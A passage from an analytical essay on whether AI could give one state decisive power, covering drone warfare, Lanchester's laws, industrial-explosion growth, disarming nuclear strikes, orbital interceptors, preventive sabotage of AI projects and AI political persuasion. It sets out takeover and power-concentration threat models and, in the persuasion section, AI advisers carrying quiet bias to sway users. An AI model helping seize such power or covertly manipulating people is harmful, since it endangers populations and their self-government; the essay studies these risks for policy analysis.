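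Calcara and colleagues tested this on three wars that enthusiasts had cited as proof of a revolution: Libya in 2019 and 2020, Syria from 2011 to 2021, and Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Air defenses, electronic warfare and skilled personnel mattered in all three. Drones were vulnerable to air defenses and electronic warfare, and they needed expensive equipment and trained people to support them. Troops on the ground could still hide. The researchers concluded that drones were unlikely to shift the balance toward offense or to cancel out differences in military power.

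Their evidence concerned large drones that fly at medium altitude, weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff and usually return to base. Against Russia's air defenses, these drones seemed as vulnerable as the theory predicted. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare estimated a 90% chance that the Gray Eagle, an American drone of this kind, would be shot down. But most of the drones that later dominated the war in Ukraine were small or flew one way, and an army can tolerate losing them.

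The later fighting supports Calcara and colleagues' view of ground offensives, since both sides had plenty of cheap drones and neither could break through. Their account of competition between hiders and finders also fits the contest between infiltrators and drone operators. The rapid copying that CNAS observed in 2024 helps explain why no new drone gave either side a decisive edge for long.

Calcara and colleagues' claim about differences in power has held up less well. Ukraine has fewer people than Russia and spends much less, yet it stopped Russia's advance, and cheap drones played a large part. The researchers could reply that Ukraine also had Western air defenses, satellite communications and years of practice, the kinds of support they thought drones needed. They even predicted that a great power could rebalance a drone-heavy war by giving an ally such support. Still, small drones clearly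 made that support more effective.

Drones give the attacker some advantage in deep strikes, where launching many of them can make up for heavy losses. In close combat, drones did most of the killing, as enthusiasts had predicted, but soldiers still had to advance on foot and occupy the ground.

### What a leader in AI would have to overcome

If these conditions persist, a state with the best AI could still suffer heavy losses invading a weaker neighbor. The neighbor would not need an equally good model. Small recognition models run on modest hardware and interceptors cost a few thousand dollars, so even strict limits on exports of advanced chips might not take this defense away.

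But the neighbor would need to prepare. In the war with Iran in early 2026, the United States and its allies used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days and then asked Ukraine for help, according to *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy* (Livingstone, 2026). *Iran war's new defence lesson* (Stephen N R, 2026) reports that by August the United States and India were racing to build their own cheap interceptors. If the richest military in the world was unprepared, a small state could be too. CNAS (2024) warned that China's large drone fleet could give it an edge in a war over Taiwan unless Taiwan and the United States quickly built layered defenses against drones.

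A leader's best opportunity may be to blind the defender at the start. Ukraine's defense depends on radars, video links and satellite communications, and an attacker could attack them all at once with missiles, jamming and hacking. If 1,000 drones attack a defender that normally stops 91% of them, about 90 get through. If the attacker disables enough radars and links to cut that rate to 50%, 500 get through, and they can destroy more radars.

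Such a blackout could also let ground forces advance. Infiltrators need four or five hours to walk 20 kilometers, but armored vehicles moving at 30 kilometers per hour would need only 40 minutes. The invader could then bring up its own drones and use the defensive advantage to make the captured land very hard to retake. Spare radars, several independent communication networks and drones that can finish an attack without a link would make such an advance much harder, because the attacker would have to disable them all and keep them disabled until its troops had crossed.

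## Better designs against larger production

Russia's jet-powered drones were harder to stop than its older ones because they could outrun one of Ukraine's main interceptors. A country with the best AI might hope for a similar advantage in every weapon it designs. Its rival might respond by building several times as many ordinary weapons. Who wins then depends on how much numbers matter in battle and how quickly each side can build.

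### Lanchester's laws

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a pair of equations for a battle fought with aimed, long-range weapons. Suppose one side has A machines, each of which destroys a enemy machines per hour, and the other side has B machines, each of which destroys b per hour. Then

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Each side loses machines at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB, and integrating both sides gives

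aA² − bB² = constant

If aA² starts out larger than bB², it stays larger, so B reaches zero first. A side's strength under Lanchester's square law is therefore the effectiveness of each machine multiplied by the square of the number of machines. The number is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

A force of 1,000 AI-designed machines, each four times as effective as an ordinary one, has a strength of 4 × 1,000², or 4 million, the same as 2,000 ordinary machines. A force of 3,000 ordinary machines has a strength of 9 million. The larger force would win with about 2,236 machines left, which is the square root of the 5 million difference between the two strengths.

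Under the linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by the number of machines, not by the square of that number. MacKay (2005) explains in *Lanchester combat models* that this law suits hand-to-hand fighting, where each fighter faces about one opponent. It also suits artillery fire at an area, because a larger force in that area gives the enemy more to hit. It would therefore take 4,000 ordinary machines to match the 1,000 better ones in such fighting. If only 3,000 attacked, they would lose and 250 of the better machines would survive, whereas under the square law the 3,000 would win.

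A small force of better machines should avoid battles in which the square law favors its enemy. It can hide, so that the enemy has to fire blindly, or it can fight the enemy one part at a time. If it met the 3,000 ordinary machines in three separate groups of 1,000, it would destroy them all and have 500 machines left, even if each fight followed the square law. AI that quickly found and isolated enemy units could therefore be worth as much as AI that designed better weapons. The larger force does best with all its machines in range at once, and it could lose almost 1,000 of them getting there and still win.

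### How well the laws fit real battles

The square law's best-known success is the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an R² of 0.99 for that battle, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the linear law scored 0.90 on the same battle, so a high score is weak evidence of which law is right. Neither law fit the tank battle of Kursk in 1943.

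Researchers have also estimated the exponent from battle data, rather than setting it at 2, as in the square law, or 1, as in the linear law. MacKay reports that the best-fitting values vary enormously from battle to battle, which makes such models of little use for predicting a single battle. He cites an analysis of many battles that implies an exponent of about 0.7. At that value, it would take about 7,200 ordinary machines to match 1,000 that were four times as effective.

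Air combat may be the closest precedent for battles between drones. Lanchester expected it to follow the square law, but Horwood, MacKay and Price, in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, found that it does not. From daily losses in the Battle of Britain, they estimated an exponent of 0.8 for the British defenders and 1.3 for the German attackers. Outnumbering the enemy hardly changed the ratio of losses. Over Vietnam, American fighters shot down more planes when they flew in larger groups, while North Vietnam lost more planes when it sent up more. They conclude that massing aircraft may help an attacker, but an outnumbered defender does better with small groups that disrupt the attack.

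Whether the linear or the square law applies could decide a war over Taiwan. *Geek of the week*, a post on the Australian think tank blog The Strategist, describes RAND simulations in which American and Taiwanese aircraft were on average 4.7 times as effective as Chinese ones, but China flew 3.7 times as many sorties on the first day. Under the linear law the better aircraft would win, since 4.7 is more than 3.7. Under the square law China's numerical advantage would be squared to about 13.7, and China would win easily. China won many of the simulations. Its advantage came largely from missile attacks on air bases, so the outcome depended on how many aircraft each side could get into the air rather than how many it had built.

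The Falklands War of 1982 shows that greater numbers can fail to decide the outcome. Argentina's aircraft outnumbered Britain's Sea Harriers by about ten to one. Horwood and colleagues recount that the British often flew patrols of only two aircraft, and that Argentine pilots who detected a patrol often dropped their bombs early and went home. Britain lost ships, but its troops landed. The Sea Harriers only had to protect that landing, which they could do without destroying most of the Argentine air force.

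Germany's air force had no such limited task in 1944. In the first half of the year it destroyed 2,216 enemy aircraft by day over Germany and lost 2,010, so losses were roughly even. But American combat sorties in Europe rose from about 50,000 in 1943 to 560,000 in 1944, while Germany had to fight on several fronts and was running out of fuel and pilots. When the Allies landed in Normandy, 300 German aircraft faced 12,837 Allied aircraft. If both sides lose machines at the same rate, the side that can replace them wins a long war, even if massing them gives no advantage in any single battle.

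### Turning a time lead into numbers

An AI leader could also use its lead to build more. Suppose two countries start with equal factories, and AI lets each of them double its output every T months. If one begins L months before the other, it will produce 2^(L/T) times as much once both are growing. The table shows what a one-year lead is worth, and how much better the follower's machines would have to be to make up for it:

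| Output doubles every | Leader's advantage in numbers | Quality needed to offset it, linear law | Quality needed to offset it, square law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 1 year | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 years | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2 |

Shorter leads give a much smaller advantage. A 93-day head start in building robots, equal to the lag Raschka found for open-weight models, would give the leader 1.2 times its rival's output if output doubled every year, and 1.7 times if it doubled every four months.

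The outcome also depends on how much industry each side starts with. If the follower starts with four times as much as the AI leader, a one-year lead with yearly doubling still leaves the leader outnumbered two to one. With doubling every four months, the leader would outnumber the follower two to one.

### Robots that build robots

Factories today cannot double their output every year, partly because nobody can manufacture more workers. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that AI able to do all human cognitive work could also operate robots, which could then build factories that built more robots. This process is known as an industrial explosion. He thinks the robots would be cheap. One that cost $30,000 and worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

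Binder estimated the speed of this process from US government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months. He assumed no new technology, so he expects the true rate to be higher.

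Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder expects total production to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. If output doubled every four years at the start, a side with a one-year lead would produce just 1.2 times as much as its rival.

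Several physical limits could slow the doubling:

- **Factories.** A chip plant takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build and a data center 1.25 to 5.5 years, according to figures in Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report.
- **Minerals.** Binder thinks these matter little, since mining makes up only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold.
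- **Energy.** If countries replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, output would take closer to two years to double. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, add that a country with plenty of AI chips may lack the electricity or water to use them.
- **Testing.** If a leader spends six months of a one-year lead testing a new weapon while its rival mass-produces a proven one, the remaining six months are worth a factor of 2.8 instead of 8, even with doubling every four months.
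- **Training.** In 1944 German factories delivered many aircraft that the air force had no pilots or fuel to fly. Autonomous weapons would ease this limit, because an army can copy one trained model onto every machine.

*Toward deep automation* calls it cartoonish to imagine humanoid robots simply replacing people in factories, because manufacturing is so complicated, though it still expects AI to increase production greatly. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a three-phase industrial explosion that starts with AI directing human workers and only later reaches machines that reproduce themselves. The first phase would favor countries that already have many workers and factories. They also discuss the case for output eventually doubling every week, which would require production methods far beyond today's.

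A doubling time of a year is therefore a more reasonable assumption for the early years than four months, and even a year may be too short. At that rate, a one-year lead would at most double the leader's numbers.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A leader that grew fast enough might not need to fight at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organization, asks whether a country could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. The argument relies on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because the economy can spend its output on making more AI and robot labor. The essay models this with the formula

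Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, and k is 0.01 per year. The larger country has twice the smaller one's output at the start, three times after 25 years, six times after 40 and 11 times after 45. The formula gives it infinite output in year 50, so it can hold only until growth runs into some limit.

Trade weakens the argument. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow the United States. A country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output to begin with. Forethought thinks this is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together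 already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. Chips, for example, depend on specialized equipment and skills from many countries. If the leading country cut off trade, it might lose two-thirds of its output for a while. Forethought replies that other countries would suffer too, and that the leader could cut off trade gradually or threaten to do so to negotiate better terms.

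According to the essay, technological diffusion is a more convincing objection, because followers can copy what the leader had to invent. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, and those robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. A small group that had seized power in a coup might do so, and so might an alliance trying to outgrow its authoritarian rivals.

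Members of a winning bloc might also fear becoming the next victims. If 51 of 100 equal members outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought suggests that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

A leading country could make its lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But if each country claimed resources in proportion to its economy, the leader would keep its share but not increase it.

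The essay also considers whether one company could own more productive capital than the rest of the world combined. If the company started with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, compared with roughly $400 trillion for everyone else. Forethought thinks this is unlikely because it would require a monopoly on the best AI, very fast doubling and a government that did not intervene.

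### RAND's model of lasting dominance

Sytsma models when a temporary lead disappears and when it reinforces itself, and calls the second case a decisive economic advantage. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, each of which may be a country or a bloc, in AI quality, adoption and hardware. It assumes that AI can replace human labor completely, works reliably and stays under human control. It leaves out alliances and other political responses.

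When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations govern the outcome:

change in quality gap = λₓ × quality gap + β × use gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap + λ_z × use gap

λₓ and λ_z are each negative if the corresponding gap tends to close by itself, for example because the follower copies the leader. β is how much the leader learns from using its AI, and ρ is how much better AI increases use. Even if both λs are negative, the gaps widen when βρ is greater than λₓλ_z. If both λs are −0.2, λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.9, βρ is 0.81 and the leader pulls away, even though its technology keeps spreading to the follower.

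A shortage of hardware can slow this process, but it can also protect the leader. A richer leader can spend more on chips and data centers, learn more from using them and become richer still.

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different parameter values. The gap closed in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the remaining runs the gap was also self-reinforcing but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

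These percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities. Sytsma drew λₓ uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so a lead in AI quality reinforced itself by assumption in five-eighths of the runs. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. The model shows that lasting dominance is possible under many assumptions, but the high share of runs that reached it depends heavily on the range chosen for λₓ, which is uncertain.

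The model also simulated attempts to stop a leader that was already five times as rich as the follower. Strong measures, including restrictions on the leader's hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases where gains in AI quality did not lead to further gains, but in only 12% of the cases where they did. A follower that waits for clear evidence of the leader's dominance may therefore act too late.

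### Who gains

If design matters more than production, the AI leader gains. Its advantage is greatest in a short war with a limited aim, where it can choose when and where to fight and the enemy cannot use all its machines at once. A small state with access to good designs could gain in the same way, as Britain did in the Falklands by disrupting attacks.

If production matters most, the largest manufacturer gains, and that may not be the country with the best AI. China builds far more ships and installs far more industrial robots than the United States, whose companies design the leading AI chips but rely on Taiwan to make most of them. Binder notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid robot for about $13,500, while Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI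 and still win the race to industrial dominance. They might, if their AI was good enough to run their factories and only a few months behind the best. The country leading in AI would then have to keep its technology from spreading, or build new industry fast enough to overcome its rival's head start.

Neither kind of advantage guarantees conquest, because attack may still cost more than defense and the rival may have nuclear weapons.

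## Whether a first mover could disarm nuclear-armed rivals

A country that outbuilt all its rivals would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, often because they are hidden in submarines or carried on trucks that keep moving. It is probably the strongest existing barrier to world domination by one state, since even a much weaker country needs only a few surviving weapons to retaliate.

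### What a disarming strike would have to achieve

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy most of its enemy's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could try to stop the rest from launching by killing the enemy's leaders or cutting their communications. It would then have to shoot down any that still launched.

Suppose a rival retaliates with 100 warheads and the attacker intercepts 95% of them on average. The remaining five could destroy five cities. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.6%. An even chance of stopping them all would require an interception rate of 99.3%.

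The result depends heavily on how many weapons the attacker destroys beforehand. The table assumes an enemy with 1,000 warheads and the same 95% interception rate:

| Share destroyed or disabled before launch | Warheads launched | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | almost zero |
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

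### How AI could make it possible

A mobile launcher that drives at 50 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within 25 kilometers of where it was half an hour ago, an area of about 2,000 square kilometers. If AI could spot the launcher in satellite images and a weapon could reach it within five minutes, the area would shrink to about 55 square kilometers.

Submarines are harder to find. Light and most radio waves do not travel far through seawater, so navies mainly listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet. AI might pick out their faint sounds by combining data from thousands of sensors. Underwater drones might also follow each submarine from port, and a country with automated factories could build a great many drones.

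AI that was good at hacking could delay the order to retaliate. If the delay kept half of the 100 surviving warheads on the ground, the average number of explosions would fall from 5 to 2.5, but the chance of stopping every warhead would be only 8%.

Secrecy would help the attacker here, as it does in hacking, because a rival has no reason to change how it hides its submarines if it does not know that an AI model can track them.

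### Why it would remain a gamble

An attacker has to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once. If the rival has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of sinking each, it sinks all four only 66% of the time. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. A small nuclear power with one submarine on patrol is more vulnerable.

Defenders can use AI too. An underwater drone that sounds like a submarine could draw pursuers away from the real one, and ten mobile launchers hidden among 90 convincing decoys would give the attacker 100 targets. A state could also spread its launchers over a larger area or adopt launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack. The attacker would then hit empty launchers, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

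Cutting communications might not be enough either, because British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AI has no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Stuxnet malware did reach isolated computers in an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive. But an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need a similar method to work on many systems on the same day.

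An attacker cannot rehearse the whole strike. It can test one interceptor against one missile, but it would need more than 400 realistic tests without a miss to be 95% sure that its interceptors worked at least 99.3% of the time. Simulations could replace some of these tests, but they would leave out any enemy weapon the attacker did not know about.

The interceptors might also all fail at once. Suppose they run the same software, which has a 95% chance of working perfectly and a 5% chance of failing completely. On average, five of 100 warheads still get through, but in any actual attack either none or all 100 would. A cautious government would hardly accept that risk, though a reckless ruler might.

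### Why a shield counts as offense

A missile shield that protects a country's cities also lets that country attack without fear of retaliation. According to Deaile's *Missile Defense Reimagined*, the United States has kept its interceptors few and made their number public to avoid threatening Russia's and China's ability to retaliate.

Golden Dome, the missile defense program President Trump ordered in January 2025, could end that policy. It was modeled on Israel's defenses. Deaile reports that these stopped nearly 99% of about 320 drones and missiles in an Iranian attack in April 2024, but later stopped only 90% or less of more advanced weapons. Even a 99% rate would let through an average of one in 100 nuclear warheads, and Israel is only about 0.3% the size of the continental United States.

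A 2025 workshop at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, concluded that the Golden Dome missile shield could not protect the United States completely. According to the summary of the discussion by Wesson, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking Strategic Competition in Space and Space in Strategic Competition*, the shield would be mainly useful against limited strikes. A country losing a conventional war might fire a few nuclear weapons to make the United States back down. To get past the shield, it would have to fire many, which would make American retaliation more likely.

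Workshop participants found no political support for trying to negate the Russian and Chinese deterrents, but concluded that the United States must keep some ability to destroy enemy nuclear weapons, partly to limit the damage from an attack. Russia and China could see that combination as preparation for a disarming strike. The participants expected both governments to take extra steps to guarantee retaliation, but thought the benefits of keeping the ability justified this.

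Rivals may also fear a missile defense that does not exist. Wesson and colleagues mention a Chinese internal study from 2020 that claimed Starlink could intercept hundreds of long-range missiles.

### What interceptors in orbit would cost

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of satellites that would ram missiles while their engines are still burning. A missile is easiest to see then, and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so only a few are close enough to any one launch site at any moment.

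Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many satellites this would take. Their model amounts to

N = 4 × M × sin(L) × R² / (v × w + r)²

Here M is the number of missiles launched together, L is the highest latitude the shield covers, R is the Earth's radius, v is the interceptor's speed and r is the radius of the launch area. The window w is the time the interceptor has to fly after the defender detects the launch and decides to fire.

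Against a missile that burns for 100 seconds, a defender who takes 30 seconds to react has 70 seconds left. An interceptor moving at 4 kilometers per second can cover 280 kilometers in that time. Only about one satellite in 1,400 would be that close, so four missiles would require more than 5,600 satellites. The model gives these results for interceptors of that speed and the same reaction time:

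| Target | Missiles | Interceptors needed | Initial cost | Yearly replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean base with hypothetical fast-burning missiles | 4 | 5,646 | $24 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Chinese silo field | 110 | 27,319 | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Russian field of Sarmat heavy missiles | 34 | 2,646 | $11 billion | $2.3 billion |

Starlink, the largest satellite network today, has about 10,500 satellites. The Russian figure is low because the calculation allows an extra 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads would have escaped. All three fleets provide only one interceptor per missile, so assigning two to each missile would double the fleets' size. The cost estimates are also optimistic, since they are based on $1.3 million per interceptor, far less than similar weapons cost today.

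AI could help by reacting faster. Cutting the reaction time from 45 seconds to 15 would reduce the fleet needed against the Chinese silos from about 33,000 to 23,000. But 15 seconds would leave people no time to decide, and Lair and colleagues warn that such a system might shoot down a peaceful space rocket.

China could undo the gain by building missiles that burn faster. If its missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the formula gives about 130,000 interceptors at a 30-second reaction time, which would cost roughly $560 billion at the same price per satellite. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that such a missile would need to be only 5% heavier.

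Rivals could also fire cheap unarmed missiles to use up the interceptors, give each warhead its own small engine so that one hit could not destroy several, or attack the satellites. A 1990 Livermore study estimated that interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the weapons needed to shoot them down, though Lair and colleagues say today's anti-satellite weapons are probably much more expensive than those in the study. US officials say Russia is working on a nuclear weapon for use in orbit, which could disable many satellites at once.

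*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* concludes that orbital interceptors are a poor choice for American security. FPRI's *Nuclear weapons in space orbital bombardment and strategic stability* (2025) gives a more favorable assessment, because cheaper launches have made space-based missile defense more feasible than ever. But it reports that China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and an orbital bombardment system to get around such a defense.

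These calculations are for intact missile fields. The number of interceptors needed is proportional to the number of missiles, so if a first strike left only ten of the 110 Chinese missiles, about 2,500 interceptors would be enough instead of 27,000. A shield that would fail against a full attack could therefore still be dangerous if its owner struck first. Rivals have reason to worry about even a modest shield, especially if they suspect that its owner can find their submarines.

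### Control over access to space

The United States may soon have a large lead in launching satellites. According to Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. RAND's *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* gives China about a 20% chance of overtaking the United States in the number of launches per year by 2030. Both estimates can be right, because a Starship could carry far more per launch than most rockets.

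A leader could use its interceptors to shoot down its rivals' space rockets too. Forethought estimates this would cost $150 billion to $390 billion to set up, or $0.6 trillion to $1.6 trillion over 20 years. The estimate assumes rockets take off from today's fixed launch sites. Nuclear missiles on trucks and submarines can take off from many more places, so a system that closed off space might still fail to stop a nuclear attack. Rivals could also overwhelm the interceptors with rapid launches, shoot them down, or threaten war on Earth.

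An early lead in space has only about a 5% chance of leading to a decisive strategic advantage, according to one estimate, and an 85% chance of giving the leader a big advantage that others could still recover from. In the 5% case, the leader wins by shutting everyone else out of space and then outgrowing them. Forethought also discusses whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Avi Parrack, one of its former researchers, expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it, though US rivals could not count on that restraint.

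### Whether a decisive advantage is plausible

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and others have argued that sole possession of powerful AI might upset nuclear deterrence and give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest define this advantage in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) as the ability to get one's way through every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They describe the capabilities needed for it as speculative.

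Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects the first country with AGI to gain much less. An AGI could make better decisions than people, but opponents in war deliberately act unpredictably, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a gamble that could have ended with the German army surrounded. Even the best plan an AGI might have found would have carried a serious risk of failure.

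An AGI could also act much faster than people. Weisiger thinks this would help on the battlefield until the enemy adapted, as both sides in Ukraine keep doing. The AGI's machines would be obvious targets, so its owner would have to keep replacing them. Faster AI would not remove the nuclear danger as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop. Under those conditions, he can hardly imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike.

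This argument is convincing if AI leaves those conditions in place. Aschenbrenner's side expects AI to change them, and Weisiger gives little evidence about the technology that could do so. The disagreement is therefore about whether AI will improve ways of finding weapons faster than ways of hiding them, and how much of that change rivals will notice in time.

Weisiger also doubts that a nuclear monopoly would bring control over the world, because nuclear powers have often struggled against enemies without nuclear weapons. The United States had one from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. But the American arsenal was small then, and the United States was not trying to conquer the world. A ruler with robot soldiers and no fear of retaliation could use force more freely.

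### Sabotage before a lead matures

A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage may want to stop it early. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) proposes using this danger as a deterrent, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed itself. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) explains that if each side can attack the other's critical AI infrastructure, neither may dare to seek dominance through superintelligence.

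The comparison is imperfect. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the rival's AI is finished. A simple calculation shows when it would look worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the rival will dominate the country if it waits, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and c the expected cost of sabotage, including the risk of war, as a share of the cost of being dominated. The country gains from sabotage if

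q × s > c

Suppose sabotage prevents domination 80% of the time and harms the state that attempts it 30% as much as being dominated would. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the state's chance of being dominated without it (q) is above 37.5%. If sabotage would do the state more than 80% as much harm as domination, it is never worthwhile.

A leading AI power with nuclear weapons can discourage attacks on its AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate. Hatz reports that Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such threats could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully. The deterrent that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* instead depends on AI infrastructure remaining vulnerable, so a leader that made its data centers safe from attack would weaken it.

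Governments would also struggle to know when to act. Critics whom Hatz cites say AI is harder to detect than nuclear weapons. A government that misjudged its rival's progress could attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late. Bombing a data center would also leave copies of a model stored elsewhere intact, though it would reduce the computing power available to run them.

Experts disagree about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest note that Hendrycks and his coauthors consider it quite probable, while Burdette and colleagues consider it unlikely. Weisiger also thinks it unlikely, as long as leaders do not exaggerate what AGI can do.

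### How a leader might reassure its rivals

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made this easy. They would not need to be certain of its restraint. Suppose a rival thinks there is an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80% chance that it would use it for conquest. Multiplied together, these give a 51% risk of being dominated, above the 37.5% at which sabotage became worthwhile. If reassurance lowered the chance that the United States would use its advantage for conquest to 50%, the risk would fall to 32%. But if the rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the risk would be 50%, which is still above the threshold.

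A promise is hard to believe when the country making it expects to become far stronger. An aggressive government could pretend to be peaceful until it had its advantage, or a peaceful government could lose power or change its mind. Patell and Guest find that spending money to show good intentions does not help much, because an aggressor would spend the same amount to avoid an early war. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but a country that dominated the world might not care about its reputation.

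Escrow is more promising. The United States could hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its word. But it would be hard to find assets that an aggressive government values more than world domination.

The United States could also try to build AI that would refuse to help it conquer other countries, by writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how models should behave. If this worked perfectly, there would be less need to trust anyone's intentions. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would need proof that no secret model existed. A model might also help invent a weapon without information about how its owners would use the weapon, or help build a successor that would assist with conquest.

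In the 1946 Baruch Plan, the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, according to research by Boudreaux and colleagues cited by Hatz. The two countries agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only in the 1960s, when each could already destroy the other. An AI leader that wants rivals to believe its assurances may therefore have to leave them able to retaliate, which would mean limiting its own missile shield and giving up the search for their submarines.

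## AI persuasion and people's resistance to it

An actor with very persuasive AI might gain power over a rival without fighting, by persuading the rival's voters to elect a leader who will give way or its officials to change sides. Nuclear weapons can deter an invasion, but they do not prevent this. In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI often changes people's minds, but most of the change fades. Outside experiments, few people agree to have such a conversation.

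### Attack and defense in persuasion

In persuasion, an attack is an attempt to change people's beliefs or choices against their own interests. Defenses include people's scrutiny, opposing messages, sources they trust, and advice from an AI that works for them. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to win people over with those needed to protect them.

People disagree about what their interests are, so it can be hard to say when persuasion counts as an attack. An AI can use the same methods to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory or into one. Most experiments measure how far AI can move opinions, but not whether the change did any harm.

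An attacker could use AI in four ways:

| Method | Whom the attacker must reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one argument | Many people, for several minutes each | Few people want a long political conversation |
| Mass production of posts, articles and videos | Many people, briefly | Everything else competes for their attention |
| Pressure on key officials | A few well-chosen people | Officials can check with colleagues and staff |
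| Quiet bias in AI advisers | People who already use the adviser | Someone may discover the bias |

### What one conversation can do

The largest experiments are reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. The researchers had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Averaged across versions of the experiment, their opinions moved 9.4 points more toward the AI's position than those of a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

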